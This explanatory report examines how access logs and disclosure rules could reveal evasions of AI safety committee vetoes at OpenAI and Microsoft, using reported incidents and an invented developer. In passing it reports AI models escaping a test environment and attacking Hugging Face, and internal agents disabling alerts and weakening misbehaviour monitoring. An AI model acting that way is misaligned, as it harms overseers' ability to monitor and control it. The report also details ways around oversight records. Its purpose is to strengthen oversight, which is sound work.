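# Disclosure and reporting rules that expose the evasion of AI safety vetoes

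## What is an AI safety veto, and what would it take to notice that one was evaded?

An AI safety veto is the power of a committee or board to block or delay the training, release or use of an AI model on safety grounds. Other people in the company build, sell and run the model, and ideally those who hold the veto have no stake in the launch date. OpenAI has set up two bodies with this power, one of them jointly with Microsoft.

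Suppose a dangerous model reaches users and people ask why the committee did not stop it. One possible explanation is an open override, in which someone with the authority to do so set the committee's view aside and everyone involved knew it. OpenAI's December 2023 safety plan allowed overrides by design. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, made recommendations, executives decided, and the board could reverse the executives, as Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. An executive could openly override the panel by launching a model against its advice, and the board could then openly override the executive by pulling the model.

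Or the committee may have seen the model and honest test results, and still approved something it should have refused. Better testing or better members might prevent that.

A veto is evaded when somebody releases or uses a model without the required approval while the veto formally stays in force. Nobody overrules the committee, and it continues to meet with its full powers after the model is released or used.

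The boundary of evasion is a little unclear. A committee that approves a model because someone doctored the test results has made a wrong decision, but the case counts as evasion because the company shipped a model that differed from the one described to the members. An engineer who sincerely but mistakenly believes that a model is exempt, and ships it, has also released it without the required approval. Motive matters a good deal for the penalty but much less for detection, because an honest mistake and a lie leave the same gap in the records.

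Disclosure rules help most against evasion, because an evasion may leave no committee member aware that there is anything to ask about. After an override or a bad decision, the members at least know that a decision was made, and they can object, resign or explain themselves.

### The two bodies at OpenAI

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is the joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies described it in papers for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. According to OpenAI (2023), the DSB approves decisions "by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", so Microsoft needs its approval too. OpenAI wrote that the board covers deployment but not earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale.

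Microsoft described the board's procedures in more detail and dated them to 2021. The two companies set the capability thresholds together. A model that crosses one triggers a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its later use in other products. Teams from the companies prepare documents for the board on how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, on outside evaluators. After the joint review, Microsoft separately reviews the model as it will work inside a product. OpenAI said GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review, and Microsoft wrote that several frontier models had gone through the process.

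Neither company named the board's members, gave the threshold or explained who decides that a model has crossed it. The last omission is probably the most serious, because whoever decides this also determines whether the board hears about the model at all. The descriptions are also three years old, and both companies wrote that the process might change.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of the organisation's own directors. OpenAI (2024) formed it in May 2024, led by four directors including the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had no veto at first and could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee, without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a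 retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

The SSC has been a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It oversees safety practices in both. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation did not list the other members when it announced his appointment. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter that The Independent published as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, so it now has five if nobody has left.

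The decisions that need the SSC's approval are less clear than its membership. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) described the committee's job as oversight of "major model releases" but did not define "major". OpenAI's later agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and the power to require protective measures, up to halting releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security" here. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions the approval right covers.

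There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press that its members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether they had ever halted a release, because their proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer in court, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain recounts his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had held up other releases by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. This suggests that the committee scrutinizes the releases that reach it. But "request" implies less authority than a veto, and if management has complied every time, outsiders have not seen what happens when it refuses.

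A withheld model does not prove that a veto was used either. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that explanation but does not mention the SSC. Withholding the model may have been an ordinary management decision.

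### Ways around a veto

Evasion takes five main forms:

- The people releasing the model never submit it to the committee.
- Someone tells colleagues that the committee has approved the model when it has not.
- Someone tells colleagues, falsely, that this model does not need the committee's approval.
- Someone alters a review document, either the test results before the committee reads them or the conditions after it has agreed to them.
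- The company gives the model to real users but calls the release a test, and treats tests as outside the committee's remit.

In one reported case, Mira Murati said in a sworn statement that Altman falsely told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). In another, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

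All five are hard for the committee to detect, largely because its files list only what people have submitted. If a model is missing from the list, it may not exist yet, it may fall below the threshold, it may still be in training, or it may be running in a product that thousands of people use. The committee can't tell from its files which of these is true.

To detect evasion, somebody has to compare the list of releases the committee has approved with a list of the models actually in use that need approval. Any model on the second list but not the first has evaded the veto. The committee holds only the first list. The people who run the releases hold the second, and they include anyone who skipped the committee.

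The comparison also requires detailed approval records. An approval for one model in one use does not cover another model or a wider public, so A has to consist of dated decisions that state which model, use, users and conditions they apply to. Even then, someone can defeat the check by altering a review document. The release would have a matching approval, and only comparing the document with the original test results, or with the decision as the committee made it, would reveal the fraud.

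A false claim of approval or exemption also makes staff less likely to object. An engineer who hears from a senior executive that the lawyers have cleared a model has little reason to check with a director.

The SSC looks vulnerable on this point because, under the September 2024 arrangement, the company's leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's December 2023 plan had offered a partial solution. As ETV Bharat quoted it, the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports "concurrently" to leadership and the board, so no executive could hold a report back from the directors. This safeguard works only if somebody has written a report on the model.

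It is also unclear whether the committee could investigate on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. According to the same report, it is still unknown whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures of OpenAI's isolated test environments before July 2026, when models broke out of one and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a committee can miss events of that size, it could also miss a quiet pilot with one customer.

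### Five questions for a disclosure rule

Several kinds of rule could supply all or part of the missing second list: logs of outside access to models, public registers of releases, published safety reports, incident reports, whistleblower channels and audits. They differ a great deal in what they catch. Five questions help to compare them, and an invented example of a release makes the questions easier to follow.

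Corvane, an imaginary developer, has a safety committee with a veto. On 2 March the committee approves a model called Tern for use by 50 outside testers, on condition that a filter blocking questions about biological weapons stays on. On 20 March a sales director gives Tern to a telephone company, which uses it in a customer-service chat for 300,000 subscribers. The sales team has switched the filter off because it slowed the replies. The director calls the arrangement a pilot and tells the engineers that the 2 March approval covers it.

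1. Does the rule cover the event? If Corvane has to publish a safety report only when it releases a model "to the public", the director will argue that a pilot with one customer is no such release, and the rule never comes into play. A rule that applies to any access by anyone outside the company would cover it.

2. Does it create a record? A duty to "ensure appropriate oversight" leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. A duty to write down every grant of access leaves a line with a date, the name Tern and the name of the telephone company. It is safer if Corvane's systems write that line automatically than if the sales director fills it in.

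3. Does the record show that approval was missing? The line for 20 March is innocent on its own. Set beside the approval record, which covers 50 testers with the filter on, it gives the evasion away, provided that it includes the number of users and the state of the filter. A form with a single box for "approved", which the director has ticked, would show nothing wrong.

4. Does it reach someone independent of those who evaded? The committee would do, and so might a regulator, an outside auditor or the public. The sales department would not. How far up the evasion went makes a difference here: a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive is independent of the sales director, but is no longer independent if the chief executive ordered the pilot.

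5. Does it arrive in time to matter? If the committee sees the line on 21 March, it can have the model withdrawn after a day. If the line appears in a summary at the end of June, subscribers have used an unfiltered model for more than three months. And if Corvane had handed over Tern's weights, the numerical values that make up the model, the customer could have copied them at once, and even a day might be too late.

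A rule that fails on any of the first four questions will not expose the evasion by itself, even if it does well on the others. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time and failed independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is a rough estimate, since the steps may not fail independently and the true figure could be higher or lower. Two rules can also fill each other's gaps, as when one requires Corvane to keep the log and another requires an auditor to read it.

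Even late discovery can deter evasion if people expect it. A sales director who expects the committee to find out in June may never start the pilot in March. In the simplest model, someone who would gain G from an unapproved release, and who faces a penalty F with probability p, holds back when p × F is greater than G. If the telephone contract is worth $2 million to Corvane, a $1 million fine will not deter the company even if detection is certain. A $10 million fine will deter it if the chance of detection is above one in five.

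In real companies, the calculation is more complicated because the gain and the penalty may fall on different people. If the director collects a bonus for the contract and Corvane pays the fine, the director has little to fear from the fine and may worry more about dismissal. The director also acts on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If everyone in the sales department assumes that nobody reads the access log, it won't deter them, even if an auditor is reading every line.

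## Which evasions are documented, and how did each come to light?

Journalists and witnesses have described three incidents in some detail, all from 2022 or 2023 and all involving the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that OpenAI shares with Microsoft. Most of what outsiders know about them stems from the dispute in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and he returned within days. A book, a magazine investigation and a lawsuit have since examined the directors' reasons.

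The evidence varies in strength, so claims are graded here. A claim is established if the company concerned has admitted it, and sworn if a witness has made it under oath. All other claims are alleged, including those from unnamed sources and from documents that outsiders cannot read.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on ordinary Bing users in India in 2022, when the DSB's procedures were already a year old. OpenAI did not release the model publicly until March 2023. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) describes the test as the model's first use outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

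The fullest account is the April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Madhyamam, they conducted more than 100 interviews and drew on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the test. They reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that Microsoft ran it without the DSB's clearance.

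It is unclear how far OpenAI went along with this. According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from people below them. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, and says instead that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. If so, people at both companies evaded the veto, whereas in the New Yorker's version Microsoft did it over the objections of OpenAI's staff. The correspondence between the two companies would presumably settle the question.

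OpenAI's directors learned of the test more or less by accident. Tasha McCauley, an independent director, reportedly heard about it from an employee in an informal conversation after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Business Today, citing Hagey's book, also reports that the test blindsided the independent directors and that they learned of it informally. Neither article dates the conversation, but it must have preceded Altman's firing, because the discovery helped harden the directors against him. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that a number of people at OpenAI knew about the test and that little came of it.

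The public could have noticed something much earlier. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post still online three months later but could not confirm that the replies were genuine. By then Microsoft had launched a new version of Bing, whose chatbot was unsettling users in much the same way. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that was built on "earlier models" and that the company had tested in India from late 2020.

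Roulston's statement may have been accurate, because a product can keep its codename while engineers replace the model underneath. Sydney could have run on an older model in 2020 and on GPT-4 two years later. But nobody reading the statement would have guessed that GPT-4 was involved, and the user on the forum could not have known either. A complaint like this one can show that a product exists and behaves badly, but users normally can't tell which model is answering them, let alone whether a committee has approved it.

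Microsoft's other statements from 2023 reveal nothing about an earlier test, because they give neither the date nor the scope of any approval. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology behind the new chatbot before releasing it. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* named GPT-4 as one of the models that had gone through the DSB's process. Both statements could be true of the public launch without covering an earlier test.

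The claim that GPT-4 was involved became public in June 2024. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) records that a group of current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter that month asking for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, said some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied it, and its spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4.

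Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. That reaction was reasonable at the time, because his claim was hedged and second-hand and had been flatly denied. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, so Kokotajlo was right about the model. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation, but its report was second-hand and the confirmation may have come earlier.

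The use of GPT-4 in India is therefore established. The missing approval remains an allegation, because the confirmation Madhyamam describes covers the model but not the review. The allegation is fairly strong because both Hagey and the New Yorker's reporters made it, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. Microsoft could also argue that a limited test of an unfinished model did not need approval. Outsiders cannot judge that argument without knowing the DSB's threshold for requiring approval.

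### The GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's compatible account, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had not approved the most controversial features.

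It is not clear that this was an evasion. If the unapproved features reached users because of Altman's assurance, somebody evaded the veto. If OpenAI held them back until the DSB had dealt with them, Altman misinformed the directors but the veto worked. Business Today's article says that OpenAI released GPT-4 "without full board approval", but this could refer to the directors or to the DSB.

Altman may also have made an honest mistake. A subordinate may have given him the wrong information, or he may have taken an encouraging discussion for a decision. The DSB's approval record would show how many features it had approved and when, but not what Altman believed.

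Altman has publicly answered this sort of accusation in general terms. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility with testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. McCauley testified by video that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony is good evidence that the directors distrusted Altman, but it does not establish what the DSB had approved, and the claim about the features remains an allegation.

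Toner's request for documents is the only one of the three cases in which a director uncovered the problem by checking. She could do so because Altman had made a specific claim that a named committee had approved three features. She had no such claim to check about the India test, and a director who hears nothing about a test has no reason to ask for its paperwork unless she routinely asks for a list of everything that is running.

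### The GPT-4 Turbo exemption

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. In a deposition shown to the jury in Musk's lawsuit on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think the model needed to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

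Murati said she then made sure the DSB reviewed the model. The day after her deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different account while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo's premise was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

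Schizer gave his opinion on what the alleged facts would mean if Molo proved them. Piedmont Exedra makes clear that he was not there to determine those facts, so his answer adds nothing to the evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. Murati was directly involved, so her account deserves more weight on this point than a lawyer's premise. Still, thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board", which sounds closer to Molo's version. Both versions could be partly right. Altman may have decided to skip the review before Murati reversed the decision, or the DSB may have reviewed the model only after its release. Comparing the date of the DSB's approval with the date the first outside user got access would show which.

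Murati is a credible witness, though not a disinterested one, because she founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. She testified that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also said that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard. Someone out to damage him would probably have left that out. Kwon, the head lawyer, also supports her account, as he denied saying what Altman attributed to him, according to thezvi's summary.

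Sworn testimony supports the claim that Altman gave a false assurance, but the release without review is only alleged. If Murati's account is correct, she stopped an attempted evasion.

The verdict could not by itself resolve the discrepancy over whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, because the jury did not have to decide that question to rule on Musk's case. Musk claimed that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company and abandoned its charitable goals, and he sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm.

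The directors heard about the assurance through Sutskever, who both worked at the company and sat on the board. He had collected dozens of examples of what he regarded as Altman's dishonesty, many backed by screenshots from Murati. The directors were lucky that he held both roles, because most employees who catch an executive in a false statement don't have a colleague on the board, and a director who didn't work at the company would have been far less likely to see the messages.

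### Incidents that resemble evasion

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after the complaint about Sydney appeared on Microsoft's forum. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". But failing to inform the directors is different from evading a veto, and there is no sign that ChatGPT needed the DSB's approval. It originally ran on a model older than GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review.

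Google's launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 looks more like an override. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had said that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, Gennai replied that senior leaders from other groups had also taken part in the decision. A Google spokesperson said that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

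Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that, according to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments". The label was meant for the public, but it could also persuade an internal reviewer that a product with many thousands of users is still a test. Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India shows how little separates a test from a release.

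Two prominent episodes from 2026 raise different problems. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the company's published safety commitments. In the other episode, AI agents left their test environments without anyone deciding to release them.

### How long discovery took

The delays below run from 23 November 2022 for the India test, from the end of 2022 for the GPT-4 features, and from November 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo. They are approximate because nobody has published the exact dates of the test or the conversations.

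| Case | Strength of the evidence | First to notice, and how | When OpenAI's directors knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India test | Use of GPT-4 established; missing approval alleged | OpenAI staff, who reportedly advised against the test | By November 2023, after an employee told McCauley | 18 months later, from Kokotajlo; Microsoft's confirmation came by April 2026 |
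| GPT-4 features | Alleged | Toner, by asking for the documents | When Toner checked; date unknown | 27 months later, from Hagey |
| GPT-4 Turbo exemption | False assurance sworn; release without review alleged | Murati, by asking the general counsel | By November 2023, through Sutskever | 16 months later, from Hagey; sworn testimony after 30 months |

The India test lacked the DSB's approval, but it is not known when the DSB learned of the test. In all three cases, somebody inside OpenAI noticed the problem well before the public did. The information then spread by conversation, screenshot or a director's request, and getting it out of the company took the longest.

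These cases are a poor guide to how often evasion happens. They are the ones that somebody noticed, objected to and later talked about, and they all surfaced because OpenAI's leadership fell out in public. Without the firing, Hagey would have had much less to write about, and without Musk's lawsuit Murati might never have testified. A company with as many evasions but a more harmonious board would appear to have none. OpenAI and Microsoft may have leaked more than their competitors, so the list doesn't show that they are worse.

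Nobody knows what share of evasions come to light, so the number of undetected cases can't be estimated reliably. Three known cases would suggest a total of about six if half of all evasions are detected, or about 30 if one in ten is. Both totals may be too high, because they count all three cases as real evasions.

Recent evasions are also less likely to be on the list than old ones. Hagey's account of the missing approval in India appeared about 28 months after the test. With the same delay, an evasion in January 2025 would become public in May 2027. A lack of reported cases from 2025 and 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

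The known cases probably also differ in kind from the unknown ones. Altman reportedly gave his assurances to Toner and Murati, who were senior enough to check them and had someone to ask. A sales manager who tells a junior engineer that a pilot is exempt from review is much less likely to be caught, because the engineer may not know that the committee exists.

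## How would a log of outside access to models reveal an unapproved release?

An access log records every time a developer gives access to a model to anyone outside the company, including partners and testers. The committee lacks a list of the models actually in use, and the log is the most direct source for one.

### What an entry has to contain

Corvane, the imaginary developer, had a sales director who gave the model Tern to a telephone company. A full entry for that grant would look like this:

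| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and identifier | Tern 1.0, with a code computed from the weights |
| Recipient | The telephone company, with its parent company |
| Purpose | Customer-service chat |
| Users exposed | 300,000 subscribers |
| Safeguards | Biological-weapons filter off |
| Start and end dates | From 20 March; no end date |
| Authorised by | Sales director |
| Approval relied on | Committee decision of 2 March |

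This entry plainly conflicts with the 2 March decision. But several of the fields are easy to get wrong.

A product name does not identify a model, as Microsoft's Sydney showed. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model called Ox Alpha appeared without a developer's name in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many models. The log therefore needs an identifier that changes when the model does, such as a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a file. Even a slight change to the weights produces a different hash. This can be too strict, because the hash also changes when a partner compresses a model to run it more cheaply. The committee would then have to decide whether its approval covers the compressed version.

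The recipient named in a log may not be the real one. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies whose parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties. This was legal, but a log that named only the subsidiary would not have shown the connection to the listed parent.

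The number of recipients is also a poor guide to the number of users. OpenAI began its June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 with 20 partners, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. The partners were based in the US, but their overseas employees could use the models too, The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported.

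Developers may not know much about the people behind their accounts. That same month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

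The safeguards field matters because some outsiders have good reason to use a model without its usual protections. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, so that they can monitor risks after release. Approval for five evaluators to use such a version does not cover a customer.

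The log should also include government testers, even though giving them access isn't an evasion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites. If the log left out everyone who was "only testing", a sales director could keep a customer out of it by calling them a tester.

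### Who writes the entry

When outsiders use a model through the developer's own servers, software can fill in much of the log entry. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four already meter usage for each request and trace requests to customer accounts. These records give the model, the account, the dates and the volume of use. A person still has to supply the purpose and the approval, although the system could refuse to open an account without a valid approval number.

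The server can't detect how many people share an account, but the volume of requests can suggest it. Fifty testers who each send 100 requests a day produce 5,000 a day. If the telephone company's account produces 90,000, somebody should ask who is sending them.

Some existing logs also disappear too soon. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. If the access log had the same limit, a committee that checked it at the end of each quarter would find about two-thirds of the entries gone. The log of grants can be kept for years with little downside, since it doesn't need to contain anything that users typed.

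Access is much harder to log when a partner holds the weights, because the partner can run the model on its own machines and the developer's servers then record nothing. In the India test, Microsoft gave users access to GPT-4. The developer can only require such a partner, by contract, to report each use with the same fields, so the log is only as reliable as the partner.

One way to check on a partner is to test which model its service runs. *KBF* (2026) does this by asking about facts at the edge of what a given model reliably recalls, then comparing the answers with those of a known copy. In trials, the method caught all 155 economically relevant substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms on unchanged models. It also found that 7 of 28 services from unofficial resellers were statistically inconsistent with the model claimed. Official partners would presumably do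 better because they could lose their contracts. The method only works on a service that testers can query, so it could help detect a partner running the wrong model in a public product, but not a private pilot that the partner never mentioned.

Hardware might eventually offer stronger proof, because some processors have a sealed area that can issue a signed statement of which model it ran. Ansari estimates that this feature is roughly two to three years from use in commercial AI services, mainly because the companies have not built it into their products. Even then, the partner could run an undeclared copy on a processor without this feature.

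### Matching grants to approvals

Someone who holds both the log and the approval records can find an unapproved release by checking whether each grant of access in the log has a matching approval. Checking whether the company kept to each approval will reveal broken conditions, but it will miss a release that nobody submitted, because that release has no approval record.

A grant passes if a single approval record satisfies all of these conditions:

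- It covers the same model version, for that recipient and purpose.
- It was in force on every day of the access.
- The safeguards it requires were switched on.
- The number of users fits within its limit, after adding the users of every other grant made under it.

The last condition adds up testers across grants so that a release can't be split to stay under the limit. Two grants to 30 testers each would separately fit under a limit of 50, although together they give 60 people access. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* describes bank customers who similarly split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

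A claimed exemption from approval should count only if the log entry cites a dated decision by someone with the authority to grant it. If typing "approval not required" were enough, staff could enter the same kind of false assurance that Murati described in the GPT-4 Turbo case.

Suppose that Corvane's log for January to March contains 40 grants of access, and that 37 of them have a valid approval. The other three are exceptions:

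| Grant | Approval on file | Problem | Committee sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University laboratory, 6 researchers, a model called Dunlin | Ended on 31 January | Expired | 1 February |
| Search company, 20,000 users, Plover 2, from 3 February | None; the committee approved only Plover 1 | Never submitted | 10 March |
| Telephone company, 300,000 subscribers, Tern, filter off | 50 testers, filter on | Wider than the approval | 21 March |

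The search company holds Corvane's models on its own machines. The committee had approved Plover 1 for the company's users, but Plover 2 arrived as a routine update and was never submitted for approval, either by oversight or on purpose. A check that started from approvals would find the laboratory and the telephone company but miss the search company, because everything done under the Plover 1 approval was in order.

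The dates differ because the entries reach the log in different ways. Corvane's servers directly record access by the laboratory and the telephone company. Every night a program compares new entries with the approvals, and the next morning it sends any exception to the committee and management at the same time. The search company reports only once a month, so its February report arrives on 10 March, 35 days after the switch. Corvane could shorten that delay by requiring the search company to report before it releases a new version to users.

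For each exception, the committee receives the log entry, the closest approval and the condition that failed. It can then ask for an explanation or have the access stopped. The laboratory probably forgot to renew. The telephone company's case is more serious, and the director's claim that the 2 March approval covered it is now in writing. At the end of the quarter, the committee receives the totals (40 grants, 37 matched, 3 exceptions) and a note of what management did about each exception.

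### Keeping the log honest

The total of 40 is accurate only if the log is complete and correct. Someone who wants to hide a release can alter an entry, delete it or never make it.

An append-only log deals with alteration and deletion. Staff can add lines but not change them, and they correct a mistake by adding another line. One way to enforce this is to give every entry a hash computed from its own contents and from the hash of the entry before it:

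hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the program that computes the hash. If someone changes entry 12, its hash changes, so the hash of entry 13 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A person with full control of the system could recompute the whole chain, but they would be caught if an outsider already held a copy of the original hashes.

A copy of the log should therefore be kept outside management's control, for example by a law firm or records company that answers to the committee. A full copy is better than the hashes alone, which would let the committee prove that someone had tampered with the log but not recover the original entries.

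The models themselves may also threaten the records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its internal agents had interfered with its monitoring (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

None of this helps find a grant that nobody logged. To find one, someone has to compare the log with records that other departments keep for other reasons. If the log lists 40 grants for the quarter, but Corvane's billing system shows payments from two organisations that are not in it, there were at least 42. Server traffic can reveal a free pilot, which produces no invoice. A partner with its own copy of the model produces no traffic on Corvane's servers, but it may pay a licence fee and should appear in any inventory of where the weights are.

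An evader would then have to falsify several sets of records at once, usually with help from other departments. A chief executive might manage this, but a sales director probably couldn't. This is consistent with Ansari's adversary analysis, in which the tools already in commercial use are reliable only with "a cooperative deployer". Developers built their usage records to bill and police customers, so an outsider using them to check on the developer can't assume they are accurate.

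### What the law requires

No AI law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a developer to keep a complete log of outside access.

The EU AI Act's record-keeping articles come closest in wording to requiring a log of outside access, but they cover the operation of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically while they run. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. The articles bind a developer only if it provides or uses a high-risk system. These logs would help to reconstruct how a recruitment tool treated an applicant, but not to establish who had early access to an unreleased model.

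The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further. Signatories keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also calls for an internal registry of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model. It would be valuable to check the log against this registry, because a partner's data centre listed in the registry but missing from the log would need explaining. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

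Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists the main duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with yearly audits in Illinois. It does not list a duty to keep a log of outside access to models.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, does not include such a log either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors access to a developer's records, but it would not make the developer create this log. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company that called its pilot an evaluation could argue that the duties attached to deployment did not apply. Congress has not passed any of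 the federal proposals, as Tam points out in *United States*.

Other proposals would make companies identify their customers, following the "know your customer" rules for banks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended this for companies that sell the computing power behind frontier AI. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg adds that the proposal extended to the companies' foreign resellers. These schemes would mainly help a government find out who is training a model. They could identify the recipients in an access log, but they don't involve comparing the log with a safety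 committee's approvals.

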